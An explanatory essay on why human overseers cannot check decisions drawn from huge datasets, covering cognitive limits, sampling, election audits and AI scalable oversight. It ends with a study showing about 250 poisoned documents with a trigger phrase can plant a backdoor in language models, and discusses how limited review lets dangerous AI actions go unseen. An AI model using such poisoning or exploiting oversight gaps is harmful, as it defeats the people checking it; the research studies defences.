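# Human Limits and the Oversight of Decisions Made from Large Datasets

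## The problem of overseeing a decision no one can read in full

Governments, banks, hospitals and technology companies make many of their decisions by running a computer system over more records than a person could read in a lifetime. Someone usually still has to answer for the outcome, such as a manager who approves it or a minister who defends it, and a court may ask either of them to explain it. Human oversight means that this person can accept, reject or correct the system's decision. This is fairly easy when the person can check the decision against the facts, but when there are millions of records, the person doesn't have time to read them, even if they are all available.

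### An agency with 10 million files

A hypothetical benefits agency holds 10 million case files, one per applicant. Each file contains forms, payslips, medical letters and caseworkers' notes. Once a year, the agency's system goes through every file and grants or denies a benefit, and the agency's director must approve the results before any money is paid. An experienced caseworker needs about ten minutes to read one file and judge whether the system decided correctly. At that rate, checking every file would take about 1.67 million hours, or about 833 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

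The director's choice is a data-driven decision, meaning one whose justification lies in a large body of records. She is its overseer, the person who must accept, reject or correct it and answer for it. Real organisations often split this job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes an operator who monitors single outputs, a domain expert who reviews borderline cases, developers who study the system's behaviour over time and a compliance officer who watches how operators and developers communicate. One director is a simplification, but if four people divided the reading equally, each would still need more than two centuries to finish.

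Inspection means looking at the data or reasoning behind a decision. Checking only the total cost or the number of complaints is not inspection, because those are results of the decision. A director's inspection budget is the time and attention she can give to inspection. Suppose it is two working weeks, or 80 hours. That is enough to read 480 files at ten minutes each, or about one in every 21,000. Any further inspection has to be done through a helper, which is a machine that searches, sorts, summarises, argues or judges on her behalf.

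Before signing, she would like to know whether three claims are true:

- "Fewer than 2% of denials are wrong."
- "No file was altered."
- "No two files contradict each other."

If the system denied a million applications, the claim about denials would hold even if 19,999 people were wrongly refused support. But a single doctored payslip would make the claim about alteration false, and a competent forgery looks like any other page. Contradictions are hard to spot because each file can be plausible alone. Two parents in different cities might each list the same child as living with them full time, and only someone who compares the two files will notice. Ten million files form about 50 trillion pairs, and comparing them at one second per pair would take nearly 7 million working years.

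### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, gave the classic account of how people decide with too little time. His autobiography, *Models of My Life*, describes a field experiment that he and his colleagues ran around 1940 in California's State Relief Administration to find what caseload per social worker would make the agency work best. The study produced so much data that the team took it to IBM's plugboard machines in Los Angeles.

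When Simon wrote *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), economists modelled a chooser who knows every option, can work out what each would lead to and ranks all the outcomes on a single scale. Simon found no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform these computations, or could. He wanted a theory of choice that fitted the information and computing capacity people actually have. He later called this bounded rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to 1957.

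Simon proposed replacing the search for the best option with a search that stops at a satisfactory one, which he named satisficing. The chooser divides outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory and stops on finding one. In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer that reaches it, without waiting to learn whether a better one would have come. This can shrink a search enormously. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By working backwards from clearly won positions, he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100.

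In chess, the method saves work only if the positions a player can recognise as won make up a fair share of those that really are won. The house seller can easily see that an offer of $16,000 is more than $15,000. The director has also settled for good enough, in her case an error rate below 2%, but the error rate of the year's decisions is not known in advance. Satisficing lowers the standard she has to apply, but she still needs a way to tell whether the decisions meet it.

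Simon also explained why supplying more information does not help. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes at length a talk in which he observed that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so most of the burden falls on the reader. His example was a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events produced a surge of messages. The ministry bought much faster printers, and apparently nobody asked whether the officials, or the minister, could read what came out. A helper that hands the director a 3,000-page digest of the files would repeat the mistake.

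Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, describes dividing a decision among many specialists as one of the standard ways organisations make it tractable. The agency could hire 833 caseworkers, a plausible number for a large welfare department, and have every file read within a year. The director would then have reports from 833 people instead of 10 million files, and she would need some reason to believe the reports.

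### The argument in five premises

That last difficulty is general, and it can be set out as an argument:

1. Responsible oversight of a decision requires grounds for believing that the decision is right.
2. For a data-driven decision, those grounds lie in data that the overseer cannot inspect within the budget.
3. A helper can process the data.
4. Relying on a helper requires grounds for believing the helper.
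5. If those grounds also exceed the budget, the helper has moved the problem without solving it.

Someone who denies premise 1 thinks that accountability is enough. The director signs, and if the decisions turn out badly, she resigns or the agency pays compensation. This arrangement is coherent and may give her a strong motive to take care, but it gives her no way to act on that motive, since she signs good and bad decisions alike. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) goes further than premise 1. It calls approval without comprehension meaningless in AI laboratories where staff approve code written by AI, and proposes that independent auditors question the responsible staff and halt the work if nobody can explain it. Premise 1 requires less, because grounds could include a long record of correct decisions, which the director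 can appreciate without understanding how the system reached them. Even the proposed audits do not require staff to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour.

Premise 2 is easier to attack, because the director can sometimes get the grounds she needs. She can estimate the error rate from a random sample of denials. She can also learn of some wrongful denials through appeals, without anyone reading the rest of the files, because people who were wrongly refused have a reason to complain. But she won't hear from people who never learn that they could appeal, and people who receive money by mistake rarely report it. So the premise is false for some claims and true for others. It looks weakest for "fewer than 2% of denials are wrong" and much stronger for the other two claims, where one file or one pair among trillions can determine whether the claim is true.

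Hardly anyone would now deny premise 3 if "process" means reading and sorting, but whether the helper judges well is a separate question. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that human oversight will remain too expensive to apply to every action of a powerful AI system, and describes an increasingly common solution, which is to have a cheaper AI judge do the checking. Such a judge can cover far more cases, but it will be less accurate than expensive human review and typically weaker than the system it checks.

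People have grounds for relying on calculators, because generations of users have compared them with one another and with sums worked by hand, and would soon notice a faulty one. The calculator is therefore a poor example for the natural objection to premise 4, that people can rely on a helper without any particular grounds. A new helper reading the agency's files has no such history, and building one requires somebody to know the right answers in enough cases. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the resulting circle as a potential "dependency trap", in which people want AI to extend their abilities where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, but need human judgment in those same areas to be confident that the AI remains reliable.

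The best reply to premise 5 is that moving a problem can be worth doing. A helper that is usually right would improve the agency's decisions on average, even if the director could never confirm it. This reply might settle the issue if only the number of people wrongly refused mattered. But the director also has to notice when the helper goes wrong, whether through a fault or tampering, and under this arrangement she can't tell a year when that happens from any other.

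The condition in Premise 5 does not always hold, though. If a helper reports that two particular files contradict each other, the director can read both in twenty minutes and see for herself, even if she has no idea how the helper found them and suspects it is broken. If it reports instead that no two files contradict each other, there are no particular files she can read to check this, and she must take the answer on trust. Because the same helper can give both kinds of answer about the same files, a general verdict on whether machines deserve trust would not tell her what to do. She needs to know whether she would discover a false answer within her 80 hours.

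### Too much to read, or too hard to understand

Researchers in AI safety study a problem much like the director's, which they call scalable oversight. Dario Amodei and colleagues introduced it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with the example of a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its designers would base its reward on how pleased the user would be after examining the office closely for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, which would miss a mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues described the problem as a "limited oversight budget", meaning a shortage of time.

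The emphasis had changed six years later, when Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. The supervisor of such a system may lack the ability to judge its work, and more time might not fix that.

Both difficulties could arise at the agency. Any caseworker can check whether an applicant's income was below the legal limit, but there are 10 million applicants. Suppose instead that the system denied a claim because thousands of weak signals formed a statistical pattern that no one can put into words. A caseworker could study that file for years without learning whether the denial was sound.

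Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* that people focus too much on AI actions that humans can't understand. He accepts that such actions exist, but he thinks the more central use of scalable oversight is for an AI that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand, but only after a prohibitively long time. The aim is then to get better oversight from each hour of human work. He reasons that an organisation with many actions to oversee can give each one only a tiny fraction of the labour available to the whole project. Many actions will therefore be too subtle to understand in the time allotted, though people could understand them with more time. He expects this to be the usual situation with the first really consequential AI systems, which he thinks may not be much smarter than people.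 If reviewers could expose one of their dangerous actions by devoting all the project's labour to it, then they miss it because they give it so little of their time.

"Understand" has a modest meaning here. In the discussion below the post, Ryan Greenblatt uses the example of an AI that submits a change to a program. The reviewer has to know the purpose of the change and enough about the surrounding code and tests to rate the work and spot anything harmful. Another reply adds that the reviewer need not know the best possible solution, only how good the proposed one is. A caseworker reading a benefits file is in much the same position. Shlegeris also distinguishes between oversight that covers too few cases and oversight that arrives too late. A benefits agency would face both problems, since a correct ruling is not much use to a tenant who has already been evicted.

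Bowman and colleagues tested one task of each kind. In one, people answered specialist exam questions that most of them lacked the knowledge to answer. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants could question an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each task had 100 questions and results from four people, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant per group. The experiment was small, but it suggests that an unreliable assistant can help people who lack the time to read everything, as well as people who lack knowledge. However, the researchers used an answer key to establish this, and the director does not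 have one.

More recent evidence from AI companies favours Shlegeris's emphasis. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The researchers warn that the volume of code could overwhelm human reviewers long before the code becomes too hard for an expert to understand. They found no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

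Even so, extra time does not fix every mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of methods that train AI on people's ratings, classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable. It lists as fundamental the problem that people judge hard examples badly even with perfect information and extended time. Shlegeris acknowledges that the distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" blurs when checking something would cost more than the whole budget. The director could not do 833 years of reading alone, but a government willing to pay 833 caseworkers could have it done, at great expense.

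The contradiction claim fits his picture least well. He imagines many separate actions, each of which a person could assess given enough time, and the income checks are like that. But 833 caseworkers could each understand every file they were given and still miss a child who appears in two files that went to different caseworkers.

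## Human limits of time, memory, relationships and attention

Time is only one of the limits on a reader. A caseworker who lived for 833 years and read all 10 million files herself might miss the child too, because she could have forgotten the first file by the time she reached the second. Psychologists have also measured how much people can hold in mind, how many variables they can relate at once and how often they overlook something rare. An aid that eases one of these limits can leave the others unchanged.

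### Reading speed and bits per second

For decades, textbooks put normal silent reading at about 300 words a minute. Marc Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated 238 words a minute for English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. Some of the older estimates came from very easy material, such as 30-word paragraphs at primary-school level. A caseworker reading 238 words a minute gets through 2,380 words in ten minutes, so the agency's allowance of ten minutes per file is enough only for a short file and leaves her no time to stop and think.

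Training her to read faster would not change much. Readers' eyes move in jumps, stopping four or five times a second and taking in seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. Brysbaert cites an earlier review that concluded nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. People can scan a text for particular words at perhaps 650 words a minute. At that pace the director could cover about 1,300 files instead of 480 in her 80 hours. She might find every file that mentions an eviction, but she would not know whether the system had decided those cases correctly.

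Some datasets are much larger than the agency's. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that a 20-year-old has taken in 30 million to 400 million words, and that developers train large language models on a thousand to a hundred thousand times as many. Reading a trillion words at Brysbaert's rate would take 4.2 billion minutes, or about 35,000 working years.

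In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) tried to express the speed of human behaviour as a single number, in bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A skilled typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. To check whether slow fingers explained this rate, Zheng and Meister looked at competitors who inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one competitor needed about 5.5 seconds of inspection, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. By comparison, the senses gather roughly a billion bits a second.

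Individual results vary more than the headline figure suggests. Zheng and Meister list about 5 bits a second for memorising strings of binary digits and 28 to 45 for reading. Applying their assumptions about typing to Brysbaert's reading speed gives about 20. The estimate is therefore good to within a factor of a few, and even the highest of these rates is tiny compared with a billion bits a second.

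The main objection to the limit is that it ignores the unconscious control of movement. Xie and Alanwar summarise a published version of this objection by the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit does hold for deliberate thought. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate. He still found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include judging a benefits claim.

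A greater problem with applying the figure to oversight is that it doesn't measure understanding. Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the force of the keystroke doesn't. A short sentence can also convey a great deal to a listener who shares the speaker's background, even though it contains few bits. So nobody can work out from 10 bits per second how much of a file the director has understood.

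The figure does give a rough idea of how fast she could state her conclusions. Suppose she knew the right answer for every applicant without reading anything, and one application in ten deserved a denial. Because most answers would be approvals, each answer would carry slightly less than half a bit on average, and the full list would contain about 4.7 million bits. At 10 bits a second, she would need 130 hours to state them all, but she has only 80. She could list only the system's mistakes far more quickly if she knew which decisions were wrong.

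### Holding a few things in mind

Working memory keeps information available for a few seconds while a person thinks with it. In 1956 the American psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. *The Magical Mystery Four*, by the American psychologist Nelson Cowan, gives a lower figure, describing a central store of three to five meaningful items in young adults. The two estimates are compatible because how much people can repeat back depends on the task, and they can increase it by rehearsing or grouping the items. Cowan was estimating the more constant underlying capacity.

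But a single item in memory can contain a lot of information. Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a familiar group that a person remembers as one unit, and chess masters recall positions in chunks that novices don't have. An experienced caseworker might remember a seasonal worker with two children and rent arrears as one well-known type of case, while a trainee would have to remember three separate facts. Mathematicians benefit much more from chunking because they give names to complicated ideas. Xie and Alanwar cite an analysis of Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, in which the fully written-out length of a definition grows exponentially with the number of layers of earlier definitions beneath it, while its length on the page stays about the same.

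But a chunk helps only while a person doesn't need the details in it. If the seasonal worker's claim depends on the date of one payslip, the caseworker has to realise that the date matters and then open the file again.

Memory for how things go together seems to fail sooner than memory for the things themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, ran two experiments, each with 20 students. A row of two to eight frames appeared on a screen, and a word appeared in each in turn for 0.9 seconds. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and in most trials the student had to pick the word that had been there from a set of options. The options could include words from other frames and words not on the list.

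Students made more mistakes with longer lists, and nearly all of the increase came from choosing a word that belonged in another frame. They seldom chose a word that had not been on the list. In one experiment Oberauer reused the same 16 words, so that even the words missing from a list were familiar from recent trials. Students then chose the missing words somewhat more often, but still much less often than misplaced words. In both of Oberauer's statistical models, memory for which word went where got worse as the lists grew. Memory for the words themselves appeared to decline in one model, though this was uncertain, and improved slightly in the other.

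A caseworker trying to remember several files at once could easily make this kind of mistake. She might correctly remember a disability certificate and an unusually low income but attach them to the same applicant when they came from different people. Oberauer tested memory for single words over a few seconds, so his results can't be used to predict how often this would happen in an office, where she can also recheck the files.

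### Relating several variables at once

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker and colleagues tested a limit that remains even when all the information is in view. Their 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in interpreting the kind of data in the test. Each problem paired a bar chart of invented data on an everyday topic with a verbal description, and participants chose the wording that made the description match the chart.

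One topic was cakes. People might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. It is a difference between two differences:

(fresh carrot − frozen carrot) − (fresh chocolate − frozen chocolate)

If that result depended on whether the cakes had icing, the interaction would be three-way, and it would become four-way if the effect of the icing depended on the cakes' size. Each variable had two values, so every extra variable doubled the number of bars needed to show all the combinations, from 4 to 8 to 16 to 32.

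Problems with more variables might be harder simply because there is more to look at. To rule this out, the researchers compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars and about as much text. They compared a four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems in the same way.

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that a structure with four variables is at the limit of what people can process. Confidence fell as well. *How much information is too much information?* (2005), the University of Queensland's announcement of the results, quotes a typical comment on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

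People normally deal with a problem that is too large by splitting it into parts. They can add up a long shopping bill in sections because the subtotal for vegetables is the same whatever the meat costs. An interaction between variables is much harder to split. Looking only at chocolate cakes doesn't show how flavour changes the preference for freshness, and averaging across flavours loses that information. The descriptions did encourage participants to take one shortcut, treating the preference for fresh over frozen as a single thing, but they still had to work out how every other variable affected it.

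Other tasks point to a similar number, so the evidence for a general limit does not rest only on thirty people doing one kind of puzzle. In *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* (2015), Hansell, Halford and colleagues describe earlier research in which most two-year-olds could relate two things in a single decision, most five-year-olds three, and young adults four. They gave three tests of this ability to 787 people, mostly adolescent twins and their siblings. In one, participants filled a cell in a grid where each symbol could appear only once in any row or column. Their combined scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.48 with working memory, so the two abilities overlap, but differences in one account for only about 23% of the variation in the other.

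When a task exceeds the limit, people may give up, which at least shows that something is wrong. Halford warned that they may instead fall back on a simpler version of the task that leaves out some of the variables, especially under time pressure. Suppose that the income limit for a benefit depends on household size, hours worked, disability and housing costs, and that each of these changes how the others count. A hurried caseworker might check income against household size alone and pass the file, and her manager, seeing a completed review, might not know that she had left out the other factors.

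The number of possible relationships between files is a further difficulty. A relational property is a property of several records taken together that no single record shows, such as the contradiction between the two parents' files. Each of the agency's 10 million files can pair with 9,999,999 others, which gives about 50 trillion pairs, counting each pair once. Even checking every pair would not be enough. If three siblings each claim an allowance for providing half of their mother's care, any two of the claims could be true together, but all three could not. Ten million files form about 1.7 × 10²⁰ groups of three, more than three million times the number of pairs.

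### Overlooking what is rare

A doctored payslip involves one file and perhaps one suspicious figure, yet a reader with the page in front of her can still miss it, partly because attention fades. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock face for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Within about half an hour, they began to miss more of them. Psychologists have since found this vigilance decrement in many monitoring tasks, but a payslip, unlike the jumping pointer, stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for cancer screening, where a specialist can study each image for as long as she likes.

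People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they can take their time. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how many of the images contained one. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets can be even rarer in real screening. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have it.

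This could happen because searchers become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards demanding more evidence, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from their surroundings. Professional radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

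The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Caseworkers seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect on them. In some experiments without feedback, people classifying items began to broaden a category as its examples became rarer. Caseworkers who rarely see a wrongful denial might therefore make the opposite error and start to flag sound denials, which would waste time but would not hide errors.

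A newer explanation for why people miss rare targets is that their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed results from 60 people who searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the two frequencies. The researchers relied on people's own reports and did not control when their minds wandered, so the direction of cause is less certain than the title implies. If mind wandering does cause the misses, shorter shifts might help more than telling reviewers to be suspicious.

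Missed errors would also distort the director's own check. Suppose that 2.5% of denials are wrong, which is above her limit of 2%, and that she uses her 80 hours to review 480 denials. On average, 12 of them will be wrong. If she misses 30% of those, as Wolfe's searchers did with their rarest targets, she will find about eight, estimate the error rate at roughly 1.75% and sign. Reading a file is a different task from searching an image, so her miss rate could be lower or higher. It could well be higher if the system's verdict is on the first page, because people tend to go along with a machine's recommendation (automation bias).

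### What notes, charts, databases and teams can do

People invented writing, charts, databases and offices to get past these limits. They largely succeeded, but each aid helps with only some of the limits.

Notes are the best remedy for weak memory, including the kind of error that Oberauer found, because a written figure stays next to the right name. They can also overcome the limit on relating variables if the reader knows which relationship to calculate. Anyone with a pencil can work out a five-way interaction from 32 numbers, but may still be unable to say what the answer means. The calculation takes 31 subtractions, starting with 16 to get the differences between pairs, then eight to get the differences between those, and so on. Notes also take time. The New York Times mentions a Finnish study in which volunteers typed 51 words a minute on average. At that speed, the director would need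 nearly eight hours, a tenth of her available time, to type 50 words on each of 480 files.

A chart can save time and memory by reducing a million records to a few bars that a person can take in within a minute. It helps less with the limit on relationships between variables. Halford's participants could see charts throughout and still failed at five variables. The person who draws a chart also chooses which variables it shows, and a single forged payslip does not visibly change the height of a bar.

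Databases help most with comparisons between files. If each file records the child's identity number, a computer can sort the entries by that number, which puts any repeated entries for a child on adjacent lines. Sorting 10 million entries takes about 230 million comparisons, instead of the 50 trillion needed to check every pair, and an ordinary computer can do it quickly and without lapses of attention. But somebody first has to think of the contradiction and describe it precisely. A search for duplicated children won't find the three siblings who each say they provide half of their mother's care, or a child who appears only in a scanned letter, with the name spelled differently.

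Working in teams mainly eases the limit on time. A thousand caseworkers with 10,000 files each could finish in ten months. But errors are just as rare in each caseworker's files, so the problem of attention remains. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches with many targets and giving feedback during them, but this also increased false alarms.

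The thousand caseworkers do even worse with relationships between files. Each has about 50 million pairs within her own pile, so together they have 50 billion, or one in a thousand of all the pairs. If the agency hands out the files at random, the two parents' files will go to different caseworkers 99.9% of the time. The chance that one caseworker receives all three siblings' files is about one in a million.

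The agency could group the files by address, so that the same caseworker would see contradictions within a household. The files of the parents in different cities would still go to different caseworkers, and grouping by family name would separate other files that belong together. Caseworkers could instead write a 50-word summary of every file for a colleague to compare, but the summaries would total 500 million words and take that colleague more than 17 years to read. The colleague could catch the contradiction between the parents' files only if both summaries mentioned the child.

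Meetings don't solve the problem either. A thousand caseworkers make 499,500 pairs of colleagues, and each pair would have 100 million combinations of files to discuss. The agency would need at least a million overlapping piles of 10,000 files to ensure that at least one person read both files in every possible pair of files. Reading them would take about 833,000 working years, and each reader would still have to notice, perhaps months later, that she had seen the child's name before.

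## What a sample can and cannot reveal about a dataset

The director has no time to read every file, let alone compare every pair, but she can pick her 480 files at random, so that each file in the archive has the same chance of selection. How much she learns from them depends on the kind of property she is looking for:

- An aggregate property is a total, average or rate across the whole dataset, such as the share of denials that are wrong.
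- A rare property belongs to single files, but to very few of them, such as a clumsily doctored payslip that any careful reader would recognise.
- A relational property belongs to several files together, like the contradiction between the two parents' files.
- An invisible property is one that the inspector would not recognise even with the right files in front of her, such as a perfect forgery.

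### Error rates

Suppose 2% of the agency's million denials are wrong. Each denial the director draws has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the chance would be the same with ten thousand denials or a billion. The size of the dataset matters only because she doesn't draw the same denial twice, and this makes almost no difference when she draws a tiny fraction of them.

Statisticians measure the typical error of such an estimate by its standard error. If a share p of the N files in a dataset has some property, the standard error for a random sample of n files is

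√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

N appears only in the second factor, which is close to 1 when the sample is small relative to N. For a sample of 480 denials and a true rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.64 percentage points if there are a million denials in total and 0.62 if there are 10,000. About 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors, or roughly 1.3 points, of the true rate.

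That is a wide range when the limit is 2%. To rule out a rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, the director would have to find no more than four wrong denials among her 480 files. Even if the true rate were 1%, she would have slightly less than an even chance of finding so few. She could halve the standard error by reading four times as many files, but that would take 320 hours.

An acceptable average error rate can hide a higher rate within a small group. If deaf applicants received 1% of the denials, a random sample of 500 denials would include about five of theirs, too few to show that the system made more mistakes in their cases. A reviewer would need a separate sample of several hundred denials from that group.

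### Checking an election by hand

Election officials use similar arithmetic to check vote-counting machines. In a risk-limiting audit, they examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot by hand. In *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported result is wrong, whether because of a software bug or fraud. They warn that people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong.

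The simplest version needs only a pencil. Auditors keep a running score, T, which starts at 1. Each time they draw a valid ballot, they multiply T by one of two numbers:

- 2(s − t) if the vote is for the reported winner
- 2(1 − (s − t)) if it is for anyone else

Here s is the winner's reported share of the vote, which must be above 50%, and t is a small allowance for error. If the winner reportedly got 55% and the allowance is one percentage point, the two numbers are 1.08 and 0.92. The auditors stop and accept the result when T passes 9.9. If T falls below 0.011, they count every ballot.

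These rules give a risk limit of 10%. If the election were really a tie, each ballot would be equally likely to multiply T by 1.08 or by 0.92. These average 1, so T would not grow on average, and it would have only about one chance in ten of ever climbing from 1 to 9.9. The chance is smaller still if the reported winner actually lost. But if she really has 55% of the vote, a typical hundred ballots contain 55 increases and 45 decreases, which together multiply T by about 1.6. At that rate the audit takes about 480 ballots on average, which is also the number of files the director can read.

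Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of California's 13.7 million ballots in 2008, and Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed the result by checking about 97 of them. Their calculation does not use the total number of ballots cast.

Close elections require far larger samples. Confirming a win with 52% of the vote would take about 3,860 ballots. According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), the expected sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so halving the margin roughly quadruples the sample. For a 1.2-point margin in Florida, *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) lists 46,563 draws with its own method and 96,608 with an older one.

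Auditors can check fewer ballots if the machine has recorded how it read each one, because they can compare that record with the paper. With a risk limit of 10% and no discrepancies, Lindeman and Stark's rule lets them stop after 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winning margin as a share of all ballots cast. With a ten-point margin, they can stop after 48. Each ballot they find on which the machine gave a loser's vote to the winner adds 70 to that number. The director's review resembles this kind of audit, since she has the system's decision for every file and can compare it with her own.

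Auditors also need fewer ballots when they draw them one at a time. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 random ballots can be almost as informative as all the ballots from 100 random precincts. For a statewide contest in California, Stark (2023) estimates that a method that selects individual ballots would need about 70, while one that checks whole batches would need about 26,700. The director would likewise waste most of her 80 hours if she read every file from a few randomly chosen offices.

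All of this depends on a trustworthy paper record. Voters must have been able to check that the paper shows their choices, and officials must have kept it safe. Without convincing evidence that nobody altered, added or lost ballots, Lindeman and Stark write, an audit "might be mere theater". The auditors also need a complete list of where the ballots are, because they would never draw a ballot from an unlisted box. Finally, they need rules agreed in advance for reading unclear marks.

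The draw should be hard to rig. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia announced a record 20 risk-limiting audits in November 2026, and that randomly chosen state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to generate the number that began them.

The agency may have no equivalent of the paper ballot. If one computer system both stores the files and makes the decisions, an intruder could change a payslip and the decision based on it together, and the director's sample would show perfect agreement. To detect this, she would have to compare some of the payslips with the employers' own records. Election officials can also count every ballot if a sample goes badly. In the same situation, the director can refuse to sign, but finding the right answer for a million denials would take one person 83 working years.

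### The rule of three

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million files contain a doctored payslip that a careful reader would recognise. The share of bad files, p, is one in 10,000. The chance that a random file is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n random files are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad file, the director needs this to equal 5%:

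e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and n ≈ 3/p

She would have to read about 30,000 files, which would take two and a half working years. If there were only 250 doctored payslips, she would have to read about 120,000 files, which would take ten years. If there were only one, she would have to read 95% of the files. The formula doesn't apply in that case, because the sample would be most of the archive. With her actual 480 files, she has less than a 5% chance of seeing any of the thousand doctored payslips.

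The same formula gives an upper limit on how common something is when nobody has seen it yet. After n clean files, the director can say with 95% confidence that the share of bad ones is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations has shown only that the risk is probably below 3%. After 480 clean files, the director could still not rule out nearly 62,500 doctored ones in the archive.

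Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, warns that a side effect's absence from a trial doesn't show that the drug never causes it. It also notes that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. This happens when people treat 3/n as an estimate instead of an upper limit.

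If a thousand forgeries in 10 million files each cost the agency one applicant's benefit, the director might not be much troubled, because the total loss would be a small part of her budget. But in some datasets a small, fixed number of bad records can do all the damage an attacker wants, however many good records the dataset contains.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents an attacker would need to add to a language model's training text to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger phrase. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document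 contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and random gibberish. The backdoor counted as working if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

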